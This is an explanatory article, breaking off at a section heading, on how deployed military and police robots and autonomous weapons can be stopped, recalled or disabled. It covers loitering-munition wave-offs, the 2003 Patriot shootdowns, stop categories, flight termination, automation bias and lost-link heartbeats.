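# Stopping, recalling and disabling deployed military and police robots, and verifying that it can be done

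## What it means to stop, recall or disable a deployed robot

Armed forces and police use robots that a person drives remotely, robots that navigate on their own, and a smaller group of weapons that select and attack targets after someone has switched them on. *Controllability* is the degree to which the responsible people can direct, limit and end what such a machine does after deployment. Ending the machine's actions is probably the hardest of these to guarantee, because the need tends to arise when something has already gone wrong, such as an operator misreading a screen, the radio failing, or a bus driving into the area.

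People can give a deployed machine three kinds of order. A *stop* ends its current action, such as its movement or its attack. A *recall* brings it back during a mission. An order to *disable* it leaves it unable to operate until someone restores it. The effect of each order depends on the machine. A tracked robot that stops will stand still, but a defensive gun that stops firing lets its target through. An aircraft that breaks off an attack still has to fly somewhere, and disabling it in the air makes it crash, perhaps with a live warhead on board.

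"Recall" can also mean taking back a faulty model, as carmakers do. The comparable measure for military and police robots is *fleet withdrawal*, which means taking every unit of a model out of use by an order, through software, by letting an authorisation expire or by collecting the machines.

### The machines

Loitering munitions are small aircraft with a warhead that circle over an area until a target appears and then dive into it. Israel Aerospace Industries (IAI), a state-owned manufacturer, sells two that look much alike but differ in whether an operator picks the target. According to the sales brochure *HAROP* (IAI, 2025), the Harop can stay in the air for nine hours, and a remote operator supervises the mission and can abort it. The Harpy homes in on enemy radar emissions, and IAI's *HARPY NG* (2025) advertises it as "fully autonomous" and "Fire and Forget". The Aviationist's *Let’s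 Talk About The Israel Air Industries Loitering Munitions* (2022) explains that the two use the same launch canisters and control shelter. The Harop has a camera instead of the Harpy's radar seeker, and an operator on a two-way data link with a range of about 200 km replaces the autonomous targeting.

Air-defence guns and missiles protect ships, bases and cities against attacks that leave very little time to react. The Phalanx, a radar-guided 20-millimetre gun on US warships, can search for, evaluate, track and engage a target by itself, according to the US Navy's *MK 15* (2021). It fires 4,500 rounds a minute at missiles and aircraft. One uninterrupted burst would empty its 1,550-round magazine in about 21 seconds, so anyone who wants to stop a mistaken engagement has less time than that. The American Patriot missile system also has an automatic mode that engages incoming missiles unless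 the crew intervenes.

Sentry guns watch a border or perimeter. South Korea's SGR-A1, which Samsung helped develop for the border with North Korea, detects and tracks people with cameras. Accounts differ on whether it can fire without a soldier's approval. Russia's Uran-9, an armed ground vehicle, carries a cannon and anti-tank missiles. A crew in a separate command vehicle drives it and fires its weapons.

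People make most of the decisions when police use robots. In Chula Vista, California, police pilots fly small drones to emergency calls ahead of the patrol cars. Bomb squads in many countries use radio or cable to control robots such as the Remotec Andros, a tracked vehicle with an arm. A police drone may hold its position or fly home by itself, but it does not select anyone to use force against.

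That last distinction sets apart an *autonomous weapon system*, a weapon that, once activated, identifies, selects and engages targets without a human operator intervening in those tasks. United Nations texts use the term "lethal autonomous weapon system" (LAWS), and the *Rolling text* (2025) of the Group of Governmental Experts (GGE) on LAWS characterises it in nearly the same words. The GGE discusses these weapons under the Convention on Certain Conventional Weapons (CCW), a 1980 treaty whose members decide by consensus.

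Definitions of autonomous weapons still differ on borderline cases such as mines. The International Committee of the Red Cross (ICRC), the humanitarian organisation that promotes the law of war, counts mines as simple autonomous weapons in *Autonomous Weapon Systems and International Humanitarian Law* (2025), but the US directive on autonomous weapons excludes them. A weapon can also be autonomous without artificial intelligence. The ICRC notes that air-defence systems generally run simple software that follows fixed rules.

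The older machines were comparatively easy to supervise. *Increasing Autonomy in Weapons Systems*, a report by Stop Killer Robots, an international coalition that campaigns for a treaty, describes them as largely defensive, often fixed in one place and close to their operator. According to the ICRC, almost all autonomous weapons still have a person watching in real time who can intervene. The ICRC also sees armed forces investing in swarms, offensive loitering munitions and weapons for a wider range of targets. A munition operating far away over a radio link is not fixed in place or close to its operator.

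### Who decides on an attack

A person may approve each attack, supervise a machine that attacks by itself, or only set limits before activating it.

Where a person approves each attack, the machine may search for, track and even rank targets, but the operator chooses which to strike. Many writers call this a "human in the loop". The US Department of Defense's *Autonomy in Weapon Systems* (2023), the directive that governs these weapons in the American forces, calls a weapon "semi-autonomous" if it is meant to engage only individual targets or specific groups that an operator has selected. Such a group could be a particular formation of tanks, but not all tanks of a given model.

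A supervisor, or "human on the loop", watches the machine select and attack targets and intervenes if something goes wrong. The directive's term for such a machine is "operator-supervised autonomous weapon system", and its definition requires that the operator be able to end an engagement "before unacceptable levels of damage occur".

Someone who only sets limits decides beforehand what type of target the weapon may attack, in what area, for how long and how many times. After activation, that person takes no further part in the attack.

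Approval and supervision lead to different results when the operator does nothing. If each attack needs approval, the robot does not attack when a distracted, confused or cut-off operator fails to respond. Under supervision, the attack goes ahead unless the operator stops it, so the safeguard depends on a person noticing the error, understanding it and reacting in time.

But approving an attack does not by itself provide a way to stop it. The US directive classes some fire-and-forget homing munitions as semi-autonomous if tactics and procedures maximize the chance that the seeker will find only the targets an operator selected. A person has approved the attack with such a weapon, but may be unable to call it off even a second after launch.

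The hardware alone does not show which arrangement applies. *The Pentagon's Autonomous Weapons Definitions Don't Need an Overhaul*, published in the legal and policy journal Just Security, gives the example of the Altius, a drone that can carry out a whole attack. Its American maker, Anduril, markets it with an operator "on the loop", but the company's chief executive said in 2023 that the operator still makes the final decision to engage or abort. IAI offers another of its loitering munitions with a person in control or with fully autonomous operation "as an option", so an operator may be able to stop it in one mode but not the other.

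Policy may be moving towards human supervision. US targeting doctrine, revised in April 2026, describes future systems in which AI starts actions while people monitor them, according to *Pentagon Sees Bigger Role For AI In Setting Military Targets*, a Bloomberg report carried by NDTV. A Pentagon official replied that a human is always in the loop for critical operational decisions. Both accounts can be true, because the official was describing present systems.

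People also disagree about whether limits set beforehand count as human control. *Operationalising human control*, an article on Grounded Curiosity, a website for military readers, argues that human input at earlier stages cannot replace control during use. The American standard, "appropriate levels of human judgment over the use of force", is looser, and Just Security reads it as not requiring an operator to be in constant control of the weapon. Under the stricter view, every autonomous weapon needs some working means of intervention, but under the American standard, tight limits on where and when it operates might be enough.

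### One mission, from launch to return

The surest way to stop a Harop, a loitering munition, is to leave it in its canister. After launch, it flies itself to the area where it will loiter, and the operator checks its position and status from time to time, as The Aviationist describes. Recall is easiest during this flight because no attack is under way yet. Some models of loitering munition can land and fly again if they have enough fuel, but others have no means of landing, so calling off the mission means destroying them.

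The search may then last for hours. A stop at this stage ends the search before there is a target. The longer the search runs, the more conditions on the ground may differ from what the commander knew at launch, so a time limit can partly substitute for a stop order by ending the search automatically.

The two Israeli munitions differ in how they select targets. The Harop's operator looks at the camera image and decides whether to attack, so withholding approval is enough to prevent it. The Harpy detects a radar signal that fits its programming and attacks the source without an operator's approval. If someone learns after launch that the radar now stands beside a crowded shelter, only limits set before launch or a separate means of intervention could prevent the attack.

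During the final dive an operator may still be able to abort. IAI said of its Mini Harpy, in a statement that Janes reported, that operators keep control "up to the last moment", including the ability to cease the attack at any stage. That is a manufacturer's claim, and it cannot be literally true of the last instant. The operator needs time to see the problem and decide, the signal needs time to travel and be processed, and the aircraft needs time and height to turn away:

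*time needed = noticing + deciding + transmission + manoeuvre*

The *point of no return* is the moment when the time left before impact becomes shorter than this sum. After that, no order can stop the attack. If the four steps take four seconds together, the point comes four seconds before impact, regardless of what the console still displays. It varies with the operator's attention, the quality of the link and the angle of the dive, so a single figure for a weapon would be misleading. Some weapons are designed to reach it earlier. Operators of early versions of the American Switchblade 600, for example, gave up control at the final dive, according to Just Security.

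Orders to stop, recall or remotely disable a robot all need a working connection, so none of them can get through during a *lost link*, when the operator and machine can no longer communicate. The machine's next action depends on its design and on the settings its crew chose before launch. It might circle, fly home, crash itself or carry on with the attack.

Some munitions miss, fail to explode or never find a target, and then lie on the ground where a radio order may not reach them. Designers can build in three remedies. In *self-destruction*, a mechanism destroys the munition. In *self-neutralisation*, a mechanism makes it inoperable without destroying it. *Self-deactivation* needs no separate mechanism, because the munition becomes inoperable when an essential component, such as a battery, is irreversibly exhausted. A self-destruct mechanism can also act in flight when a mission is called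 off. A draining battery cannot do this because it runs out on its own schedule, and it leaves the explosive where it fell.

### The duty to cancel an attack

International humanitarian law (IHL), which governs the conduct of armed conflict, places three duties on people who plan and carry out attacks. *Distinction* requires them to direct attacks only at combatants and military objectives. *Proportionality* forbids an attack if the civilian harm they should expect would be excessive in relation to the concrete and direct military advantage they anticipate. *Precaution* requires them to take constant care to spare civilians, and to cancel or suspend an attack if it becomes apparent that the target is not military, that it has special protection, or that the civilian harm would be excessive. Different law applies to police who use force outside armed conflict.

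The duty to cancel is the closest that the general law of war comes to a rule about stopping. It requires people to act on new information when they can, and a weapon that sends information back to an operator gives them more chances to do so than one that does not. The duty does not oblige states to fit every weapon with an abort function. Artillery shells, for example, are lawful even though nobody can call them back.

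If nobody can intervene after activation, the user has to make the legal judgement beforehand. The ICRC argues that this judgement must consider every strike that might follow, across the whole area and duration of the operation, and allow for all reasonably foreseeable changes in circumstances. That is manageable for a Phalanx defending a warship in the open sea against incoming missiles. It is very demanding for a munition that searches a populated district for hours, and more so if its targets are vehicles that civilians also drive. Partly for this reason, the ICRC would restrict autonomous weapons to attacking objects that are military by nature, such as warships and radars.

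### Existence, performance and proof

A claim that people can stop a robot raises three separate questions: whether a method of stopping it exists, whether the method works, and whether an outsider can know either.

The Harop brochure answers only the first question, with the manufacturer's claim of an "attack and abort capability". It does not state how late in the dive an abort still succeeds, how often aborts have failed, or what happens to an abort order when an enemy jams the data link. Its claim of immunity to jamming covers satellite navigation, not the data link.

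Engineers and operators find out whether a stop works by *testing* the design against its requirements, ideally under conditions as bad as those it will meet. Armed forces often call part of this work "verification", and the US Department of Defense pairs the word with "validation" for its checks of hardware and software. In arms control, however, *verification* means gathering and judging evidence that a party keeps a commitment. A state could test its stop function thoroughly without showing anyone else the results. It could also open its depots to inspectors who confirm that every machine has the agreed switch, even though nobody has tried the switch under jamming.

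States already conduct *weapon reviews*, in which they consider whether a new weapon would be lawful before using it, and can take test results into account. Other states normally have to trust the outcome. A *tamper-evident record*, a log built so that anyone who checks it can detect later changes, could give them better evidence of what an operator ordered and when. It would still depend on sensors and software installed by the state being checked, and it could not show events that the machine never logged.

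When a machine can attack either under a person's control or by itself, inspecting it from the outside doesn't show which mode its crew will use. An inspector could count the canisters on a truck and measure the aircraft inside them, and still not know whether a person will control them.

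## Stopping a robot by an operator's command

Stopping a robot by command takes five steps. The operator notices a problem, decides to intervene and sends the order, and the robot then authenticates the order and acts on it. If any step fails, the robot carries on, and the operator may be unable to tell which step failed.

### From the operator to the machine

What an operator can notice depends on the console. A Harop's operator watches video and may see someone walk up to the target. A Patriot crew's screen instead shows the computers' conclusions as icons, according to MIT Technology Review. If the computers mistake a friendly aircraft for a missile, the crew sees the icon for a missile. The crew can discover the mistake only from another source, such as a radio call or a list of friendly flights.

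Deciding to stop a robot takes longer if the operator has to ask permission. Factories avoid this delay by letting anyone press an emergency stop, though only authorised staff may restart the machine. This works because a needless stop on a production line does little harm. A needless stop by an air-defence crew could let a missile through, so armed forces have some reason to limit who may order a stop, even though this adds seconds to the decision.

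A stop order usually reaches the robot quickly. A direct radio link adds a small fraction of a second. A link through a geostationary satellite delays signals by about a quarter of a second each way, because they have to climb some 36,000 km and come down again. This delays both the operator's view of events and the order to stop. While the link is lost, the order does not arrive.

Stop commands need authentication, because without it anyone with a suitable transmitter could halt a whole column of robots. The usual method is to attach a code that only the holder of a secret key can compute, along with a counter that lets the robot reject a genuine order that someone has recorded and replayed. Computing the code takes milliseconds. Keeping keys current is harder, and a robot that still holds last week's key will reject a genuine order.

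Requiring weaker proof that a command is genuine for a stop than for an attack seems right for a bomb-disposal robot, where a false stop does less harm, but wrong for a ship's gun with missiles on the way. US launch regulations, in the copy on CustomsMobile, require that radio interference neither block a command to end a flight nor cause one by accident. Civilian drone rules don't always go this far. A draft European standard on ending a drone's flight leaves IT security out of its scope, according to the catalogue summary in iTeh Standards' *Aerospace series*.

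### What stopping does to the machine

The international standard IEC 60204-1, which covers the electrical equipment of machines, defines three *stop categories*. Universal Robots' *Stop Categories*, a page by a maker of robot arms, summarises them:

| Category | What happens | Power afterwards |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | The machine loses power at once | Off |
| 1 | The machine comes to a controlled halt, then loses power | Off |
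| 2 | The machine comes to a controlled halt | On |

Schneider Electric's *What is the difference between Stop Category 0, Stop Category 1* calls Category 0 an "uncontrolled stop" because nothing guides the machine's motion as it slows to a halt. Category 1 uses the motors to brake before the power goes off, which happens after about one second in the industrial controller that *Protective stop and emergency stop* describes. Category 2 leaves the machine powered and ready to continue. *Stop Category*, by the sensor manufacturer wenglor, says that Category 2 may not be used as a shutdown in the event of danger. This is probably because a machine with power can move again if the original fault persists.

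A category 0 stop needs the least working equipment, since a single switch can break the circuit. A category 1 stop is gentler, but the motors and their controller must keep working for another second. Designers can get some of both benefits by adding a timer that cuts the power after a fixed delay, whether or not the braking has succeeded.

Cutting power is safe for most ground robots. A tracked vehicle quickly rolls to a halt, though it may block a road, and brakes that clamp when the current fails will hold it on a slope. A legged robot, however, falls over. An armed robot also needs a way to disable its weapon. If the crew of an Uran-9 cut power only to the tracks, its cannon could still fire.

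An aircraft has no resting state in the air. A small multirotor drone that loses power at 120 m hits the ground about five seconds later at around 48 m/s, ignoring air resistance. If it was flying at 15 m/s, it lands about 75 m ahead. Wind and the slowing propellers shift that point. NASA (2020) deliberately ended the flights of two multirotors in the air to collect data on such falls. A winged aircraft might go much further. With a glide ratio of ten to one, it can travel 4 km after losing its engine at 400 m.

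The safest way to stop an aircraft's mission is to have it circle or fly home under power. In the standard's terms, this resembles a category 2 stop, which wenglor rules out for emergencies. It also depends on the most equipment, since navigation, flight controls and software must all work. The most dependable way to stop an aircraft tends to be the most destructive.

### Flight termination on test ranges

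American test ranges fly experimental missiles and drones that may stop responding to their operators. If the range's safety office judges it necessary, the vehicle must carry a *flight termination system*, equipment for ending the flight. *Implementation of a Flight Termination System*, by Curtiss-Wright, a supplier of such equipment, lists the usual chain of components: a command console, an encoder, a transmitter, a redundant receiver on the vehicle and a termination device.

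The device used to stop a vehicle depends on the type of vehicle. The Space Shuttle's solid-fuel boosters could not be switched off. NASA's *Reliability Considerations for Launch Vehicle Command Destruct Systems* describes explosive charges that would end the thrust by cutting the motor cases open along 70 per cent of their length. For an aircraft, it may be better to move the control surfaces so that the aircraft falls out of controlled flight.

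US test ranges agree common rules through the Range Commanders Council. Its *Flight Termination Systems Commonality Standard* (2025) requires that the failure of any other system on the vehicle not prevent termination, and that termination have a separate main power source. The same reasoning applies to any robot. A stop order that the main computer has to process is useless if that computer has frozen, and a frozen computer is one of the likelier reasons for sending the order. Likewise, if the stop system shares a battery or antenna with the rest of the robot, the failure of that part can block the order.

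For a remotely piloted aircraft with an autopilot, the standard requires two ways of ending the flight: a termination command over the ordinary control link, and an independent path that has priority and that the ordinary link cannot override. No single software failure may trigger a termination or disable the redundant functions.

The required reliability is 0.999 at 95 per cent confidence, which roughly means being 95 per cent sure that the system would fail no more than once in a thousand uses. The ranges treat compliance with the standard's design and test rules as meeting this requirement. The figure is therefore a prediction about the equipment, and the ranges do not require a thousand successful terminations to confirm it.

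Range safety staff operate the console, and the team flying the vehicle may not activate the system without their approval. This division makes sense because the team might hesitate to lose an expensive prototype. The Range Commanders Council's *Range Safety Criteria for Unmanned Aerial Vehicles* (2018) similarly lets assigned safety monitors stop a test that exceeds its safety limits.

The ranges also control where the wreckage lands. A terminated aircraft must become unstable and unable to glide, so that it falls inside an area the range has evacuated. If the danger cannot be confined to unpopulated areas, the 2018 criteria call for less than one expected casualty per million flight hours.

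Much of this does not apply in combat, where nobody clears the ground beneath a loitering munition or reserves a frequency for its stop signal. A second receiver that can destroy the aircraft also gives the enemy a second target for a cyberattack. A stop channel independent of the main software is still valuable on the battlefield, but only if it is protected at least as well as the weapon's data link.

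### Waving off a loitering munition

Calling off an attack during the final dive is known as a *wave-off*. The Switchblade is an American munition small enough for a soldier's pack. On an early version, the operator could take the munition out of its dive by pulling back the joystick at least four seconds before detonation, according to C4ISRNET, a defence trade publication. The operator could then choose another target or detonate the warhead in the air, but the munition could not land. An operator who aborts a Harop attack can also use the munition against another target within its nine-hour flight time, according to The Aviationist.

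US forces used the Switchblade in Afghanistan from 2012. William Nichols, who headed the Army's programme, compared it with mortars and other weapons that nobody can redirect after firing, and told C4ISRNET that wave-offs had prevented civilian casualties on more than a dozen occasions. This is probably the best public evidence that wave-offs work in combat, though it comes from the official responsible for the weapon. He did not say how many wave-offs came too late, so his account does not establish a success rate.

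A wave-off succeeds only if noticing, deciding, transmission (including authentication) and the manoeuvre together take less time than remains before impact.

Suppose a munition diving at 50 m/s is 400 m from its target, or 8 seconds from impact, when a civilian comes into view. The operator takes 3 seconds to notice the civilian and 2 seconds to decide, the order takes 0.5 seconds to arrive, and the munition needs 1.5 seconds to turn away. That adds up to 7 seconds, so the wave-off succeeds with 1 second to spare. If the civilian appears when the munition is 300 m away, only 6 seconds remain, and the wave-off fails even though the operator reacts just as fast.

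These figures are illustrative, but the speed is realistic. C4ISRNET gives the BattleHawk, a rival to the Switchblade, a dive speed of 100 knots, or 51 m/s. The example is generous in allowing only two seconds for transmission and turning away, since the Switchblade operator has to act four seconds before detonation. A Harop also dives much faster. DIMSE, a database on Israeli arms exports, describes footage of one striking an Armenian outpost at over 250 miles per hour, or about 112 m/s. The table shows the effect of changing one figure at a time.

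| Case | Distance | Speed | Time left | Time needed | Result |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Original example | 400 m | 50 m/s | 8 s | 7 s | Succeeds by 1 s |
| Civilian appears later | 300 m | 50 m/s | 6 s | 7 s | Fails by 1 s |
| Order needed 4 s before impact | 400 m | 50 m/s | 8 s | 9 s | Fails by 1 s |
| Harop's dive speed | 400 m | 112 m/s | 3.6 s | 7 s | Fails by 3.4 s |

In the original example, the point of no return for a new event is seven seconds before impact, when the munition is 350 m away. An operator who has already seen the civilian and is ready to act can wait until two seconds before impact, when the munition is 100 m away.

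Starting the dive from further away gives the operator more time before those last seven seconds but does not shorten them. In seven seconds, a person on foot covers about 10 m and a car at 50 km/h nearly 100 m, so an operator who wants to be confident about the strike has to check at least that far around the target.

Average reaction times would also be a poor guide. Suppose the total time follows a bell curve across attempts, with an average of 7 seconds and a standard deviation of 1.5 seconds. If 8 seconds are available, about one wave-off in four would fail, even though the average attempt leaves a second to spare. A useful specification would state how often people succeed at a given distance, including people who are tired or not expecting a problem.

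IAI's *MSL Mini HARPY Brochure* (2025), like its Harop brochure, advertises an abort capability without giving a time or distance. Bode and Watts catalogued 24 models in *Loitering Munitions and Unpredictability* (2023) and reported that manufacturers advertise most loitering munitions as having human approval of strikes and the ability to abort. They argue that automated targeting may still make human control more nominal than meaningful, but acknowledge that there is too little public information to determine how good the control is. Finland and Singapore have also mentioned late intervention in statements at the Geneva talks.

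AeroVironment's newer Switchblade 400 keeps the wave-off and still requires an operator's authorisation in the final phase of the attack, according to Army Recognition's *AeroVironment Switchblade 400 drone joins US Army LASSO program*. Its onboard processing helps to classify and track targets when jamming degrades communications. This can keep the munition on its target when reception is poor, but the operator still needs a working link to wave it off.

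### The Patriot shootdowns of 2003

During the invasion of Iraq in 2003, American Patriot batteries shot down two friendly aircraft and killed three aircrew, although the batteries' crews had a means of stopping an engagement. Hawley (2017) explains in *Patriot Wars* that a crew can halt an engagement in automatic mode and even abort the missile in flight. John Hawley, an engineering psychologist at the US Army Research Laboratory, had worked with Patriot for more than 35 years and took part in the Army's inquiries into what went wrong.

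The first aircraft was a British Tornado returning to its base in Kuwait early on 23 March. The battery classified it as an anti-radiation missile, which homes in on radars, and fired in self-defence. The British defence ministry found that the aircraft's "identification friend or foe" system, which answers coded radio challenges from friendly forces, had failed. The Register (2004) reports that the ministry also cited inexperienced American troops who relied heavily on technology and lacked equipment that could have helped them identify the aircraft.

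Commanders then told batteries to put their launchers on standby. The computers stayed in automatic mode but could not fire until someone returned a launcher to ready status. Hawley believes the commanders wanted a "second look" before each engagement.

On 2 April, radar interference produced a false track that looked like a ballistic missile. The tactical director at battalion headquarters ordered, "Bring your launchers to ready." He meant only to prepare, but the batteries were in automatic mode, so the first available launcher fired. The interceptor switched on its seeker as it approached the supposed missile, found nothing there, and locked on to a US Navy F/A-18 flown by Lieutenant Nathan White.

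The standby setting had served as an improvised approval step. The director's order removed that step, although he had not decided to attack anything. The same control both readied the launcher and permitted it to fire, and the director either did not know about the second effect or forgot it under pressure. Requiring a separate command to fire would probably have prevented the launch.

An Army board recommended reprimanding the director because it believed he had enough evidence to end the engagement after the launch. Hawley calls this hindsight bias. He doubts that the launch crew ever knew for certain that they had engaged an F/A-18, and he notes that the crews did what the Army had trained them to do. His argument is persuasive because an in-flight abort is useful only to someone who suspects a mistake, and a crew that believes it is shooting at a ballistic missile has every reason to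 let the interceptor continue.

The Defense Science Board (2005), a committee that advises the US Secretary of Defense, identified three shortfalls:

- The friend-or-foe system performed very poorly, as it already had in many exercises.
- Patriot did not share a reliable picture of the sky with other air-defence systems, so a battery could be "very much alone".
- Patriot's operating protocol was largely automatic, and the Army had trained operators to trust the software.

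A largely automatic protocol would suit a heavy missile attack, but in the 30 days of the campaign, batteries engaged nine enemy ballistic missiles while coalition aircraft flew some 41,000 sorties, more than 4,000 for every missile. The board estimated that with 60 batteries watching, there may have been millions of occasions on which a battery could observe a friendly aircraft. An error rate of one in a million could then be enough to cause a shootdown. The automation also had benefits. The board judged eight of the nine missile engagements successful and the ninth probably so, and none of the missiles caused damage or loss of life to coalition forces.

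The board's remedy was more operator oversight and control. *Army describes Patriot missile friendly fire problems* (Government Executive, 2003) reports that an Army briefing from July 2003 had gone further, urging crews to operate Patriot manually. After the second shootdown, the Air Force barred the batteries from firing without its specific authorisation. That made a mistaken launch much less likely, but Hawley notes that ballistic missiles often leave too little time to ask. If approval comes too late, the incoming missile gets through.

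Hawley is more pessimistic about supervision than the board. He argues that people are very poor at watching a machine that almost always works and intervening when it does not. An Army general described the job to him as "23 hours and 59 minutes of boredom followed by one minute of panic." Operators who have not been actively involved take longer to detect a problem and longer still to respond. In Hawley's view, an automated weapon with a poorly trained crew is fully automated in practice, even with someone at the console.

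The disagreement is over whether better displays and training can make a supervisor reliable. Hawley does not reject either remedy. He wants crews who know that the system makes mistakes and who practise on difficult cases, and he criticises Patriot's automatic mode for giving operators too few points at which to influence it. He also accepts that a mass missile attack may leave no alternative to automatic fire. After 2003 the Army changed its training to teach crews to question the system's classifications, but he reports that similar incidents still occurred in later operational tests, especially when events departed from the script. He gives no rates, and he is one expert describing a system he had long criticised. Even so, his account is a good reason not to count a supervisor with a stop button as a dependable safeguard unless crews have shown in unscripted tests that they use it in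 time.

### Automation bias

*Automation bias* is the tendency to rely on an automated aid instead of checking for oneself. It can lead people to miss a problem because the aid did not flag it, or to follow the aid's advice even when other evidence contradicts it.

In *Does automation bias decision-making?* (1999), Linda Skitka, Kathleen Mosier and Mark Burdick had students carry out a simulated flight task, some with a computer that monitored the instruments and recommended actions and some without. The computer was highly reliable but not perfect. Students with the computer missed roughly two in five of the events that it failed to flag, while those without it missed very few. Many of those with the computer also followed its wrong recommendations, although the other instruments were accurate and showed the error.

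Michael Horowitz and Lauren Kahn studied a task closer to air defence in *Bending the Automation Bias Curve* (2024). They asked 9,000 adults in nine countries to identify aircraft, with advice from a human or an AI aid. People with the least experience of AI were slightly averse to its advice. Over-reliance appeared among those with a little knowledge and levelled off among the most knowledgeable. If soldiers behave similarly, a short introductory course could make some operators trust AI more.

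Neither experiment tested trained crews in combat, so the percentages cannot be applied to a Patriot battery. The experiments do show that automation bias occurs even without combat stress or military pressure to trust the equipment. Automation bias is a worse problem for a stop order than slow reactions, because a slow operator may still act in time if the munition is far enough away, but one who accepts the machine's classification never considers giving the order.

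### One operator, several robots

Armed forces want one person to handle several machines. Robotics researchers estimate the limit with a quantity called *fan-out*. *Neglect time* is how long a robot can work acceptably without attention, and *interaction time* is how long the operator needs to deal with it before leaving it alone again:

*fan-out = neglect time / interaction time + 1*

If each robot can work alone for 60 seconds and then needs 15 seconds of attention, one operator can handle 60 / 15 + 1 = 5 robots. While one robot works alone, the operator attends to the four others for 15 seconds each and returns to the first just in time.

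The formula assumes that the robots need help one at a time and that the operator switches between them instantly. In practice, two may need help at once, and an operator who turns to a different screen has to work out what has been happening there. If that takes 5 seconds, the number of robots in the example falls to four, and if it takes 15 seconds, the number falls to three.

Mary Cummings and Paul Mitchell used a simulation to estimate how many unmanned aircraft one person could manage in *Predicting controller capacity in supervisory control of multiple UAVs* (2008). Adding waiting times to the model cut the predicted number by up to 67 per cent, mostly because operators lost track of the situation. The estimate still fell by 36 per cent when the aircraft were highly automated and the operator only had to handle exceptions.

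Fan-out also measures how many robots a person can keep working, not how many that person can stop in time. In the example with five robots, each goes unwatched for 60 seconds out of every 75. A problem arising at a random moment would go unseen for 24 seconds on average, and for up to a minute. That delay may be tolerable for robots searching an empty building, but it is far too long for a munition eight seconds from impact.

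The way the Harop is controlled reduces this difficulty. According to The Aviationist, an operator with several Harops in the air selects one to search and attack while monitoring the others. Each attack needs the operator's decision, so the operator can avoid having two dives under way at once.

Munitions that attack by themselves under supervision could need stopping at the same time. Suppose that two of them turn towards the wrong targets at the same moment, with the step times from the wave-off example. The operator takes 5 seconds to notice and decide about one, then another 5 for the other, and the second order needs 2 more seconds to take effect. The second munition has to be at least 12 seconds from impact when it turns, or 600 m away at 50 m/s, for the operator to stop it in time.

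Software could alert the operator to the munition that most needs attention, but operators would then tend to miss problems the software failed to flag. With a single command that aborts every attack, the operator would not have to deal with munitions one at a time. But the operator would still have to notice that something was wrong, and the command would also stop attacks that were going as intended.

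## Stopping without an operator: lost links, time limits and onboard monitors

A robot that loses its link usually cannot determine why. Hills and buildings block radio signals, enemies jam them, antennas break and consoles crash, and in each case the signal stops arriving. Designers and crews therefore must decide before the mission how the robot will respond, and which limits will apply whether or not the link works.

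### What a machine does when its link fails

A machine that loses its link can hold its position, land, return to a chosen point, continue its mission or deactivate, but its physical design rules out some of these. *Run Time Assurance for Safety-Critical Systems* (Hobbs, Mote and colleagues, 2021) notes that ground vehicles and aircraft that take off vertically can come to rest in a safe place, while a fixed-wing aircraft may have to fly in a safe circle. The table gives the main risk of each behaviour for three kinds of machine.

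| Behaviour | Unarmed police drone | Armed ground vehicle | Munition in flight |
|---|---|---|---|
| Hold | Drains its battery, possibly above a crowd | Blocks a road or falls into enemy hands | Circles until its fuel runs out |
| Land | Comes down on traffic or in water | Same as holding | Few models can land, and the warhead may be live |
| Return | Hits a wire or building on the way | Runs someone over on the way | Brings explosives back towards its own side |
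| Continue | Flies on with nobody watching for hazards | May fire without supervision | May carry out an attack that the operator would have cancelled |
| Deactivate | Falls on whatever is below | Leaves a loaded weapon for whoever arrives first | Crashes, perhaps with the warhead intact |

When a police drone loses its control link, flying home is usually the mildest response, but it depends on a stored home position. A drone launched from a patrol car that has since driven away would return to where the car had been. The drone also has to determine its own position, and a jammer that blocks the control link may block satellite navigation too.

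Landing at once avoids the flight home, but nobody checks the ground first. Technology Innovation Institute's *Building Safer Collectives of Autonomous Robots with Secure Runtime Assurance* (2024) describes one incident in which almost 350 drones ended up in water, and a 2022 incident in Perth, Australia, in which fifty were lost. A lost link may not have caused either incident, but a drone that lands wherever it is runs the same risk.

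An armed ground vehicle can halt and lock its weapon, which protects bystanders better than anything else it could do. But its own side may then lose the vehicle to the enemy or lose its covering fire during a fight.

If a munition loses its link in flight, anything it does next could cause harm. If the operator has not yet approved a target, it can circle for a few minutes and, if the link does not recover, crash in an area the crew chose beforehand. During the final dive it has no time to wait, so it must either turn away or hit the target.

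Crews can also chain these behaviours. A drone might hold for thirty seconds, climb above a hill blocking its signal, and fly home only if the link still has not returned.

### The heartbeat

A machine needs a rule for deciding that the link has failed, because radio links drop single messages all the time. A common method is the *heartbeat*, a short signal that the controller sends at regular intervals:

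1. The controller sends a message, say once a second, with the same kind of authentication and counter as a stop order.
2. The machine checks each message and sets its count of misses to zero when a valid one arrives.
3. If a second passes without a valid message, the machine adds one to the count.
4. When the count reaches a set limit, the machine stops or begins whatever other lost-link behaviour the crew has chosen.
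5. When the signal returns, the machine either resumes by itself or waits for an order. Waiting is safer if the situation may have changed in the meantime.

The machine runs only while it keeps receiving messages, so an operator can stop it by switching off the transmitter instead of sending a stop order.

The difficulty lies in choosing the limit. Assume that the controller sends one signal a second and that each has a 30 per cent chance of getting lost, independently of the others. A false stop, meaning a stop caused by chance losses on a link that still works, requires one signal that arrives followed by an unbroken run of misses up to the limit, *n*:

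*false stops per hour = 3,600 × 0.7 × 0.3ⁿ*

| Limit | False stops | Time without control before stopping | Distance covered at 20 km/h |
|---|---|---|---|
| 3 misses | 68 an hour | 3 s | 17 m |
| 5 misses | 6 an hour | 5 s | 28 m |
| 10 misses | One in 67 hours | 10 s | 56 m |
| 15 misses | One in about 28,000 hours | 15 s | 83 m |

With a five-second limit, the vehicle would stop by mistake about every ten minutes, and its crew would soon look for a way to turn the function off. A fifteen-second limit would reduce false stops to about one in three years of continuous driving. But if the link really failed, the vehicle would drive for fifteen seconds with nobody in control before it started to brake.

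The calculation is optimistic because it assumes that losses are independent, whereas jamming causes them in bursts. If a jammer blocks the link completely for 20 seconds out of every 67 and the link works perfectly the rest of the time, the average loss is still 30 per cent. But every blackout lasts longer than the limit of fifteen misses, so the vehicle stops 54 times an hour instead of once in three years. A designer who knows only the average loss rate therefore cannot choose a sensible limit.

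Sending signals more often helps against random losses. At five signals a second, fifteen misses in a row take three seconds, and random losses would cause a false stop about once in 5,500 hours. More frequent signals help much less against jamming, because a burst that blocks one signal will probably block the next a fifth of a second later.

A heartbeat shows only that the controller is transmitting. The operator may be asleep, or may be looking at a frozen picture because only the video link has failed. The controller can guard against a frozen picture by withholding the heartbeat whenever fresh video stops arriving. To guard against inattention, some trains brake unless the driver regularly presses a pedal or button, and a robot's console could work the same way.

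### Limits on time, area and number of engagements

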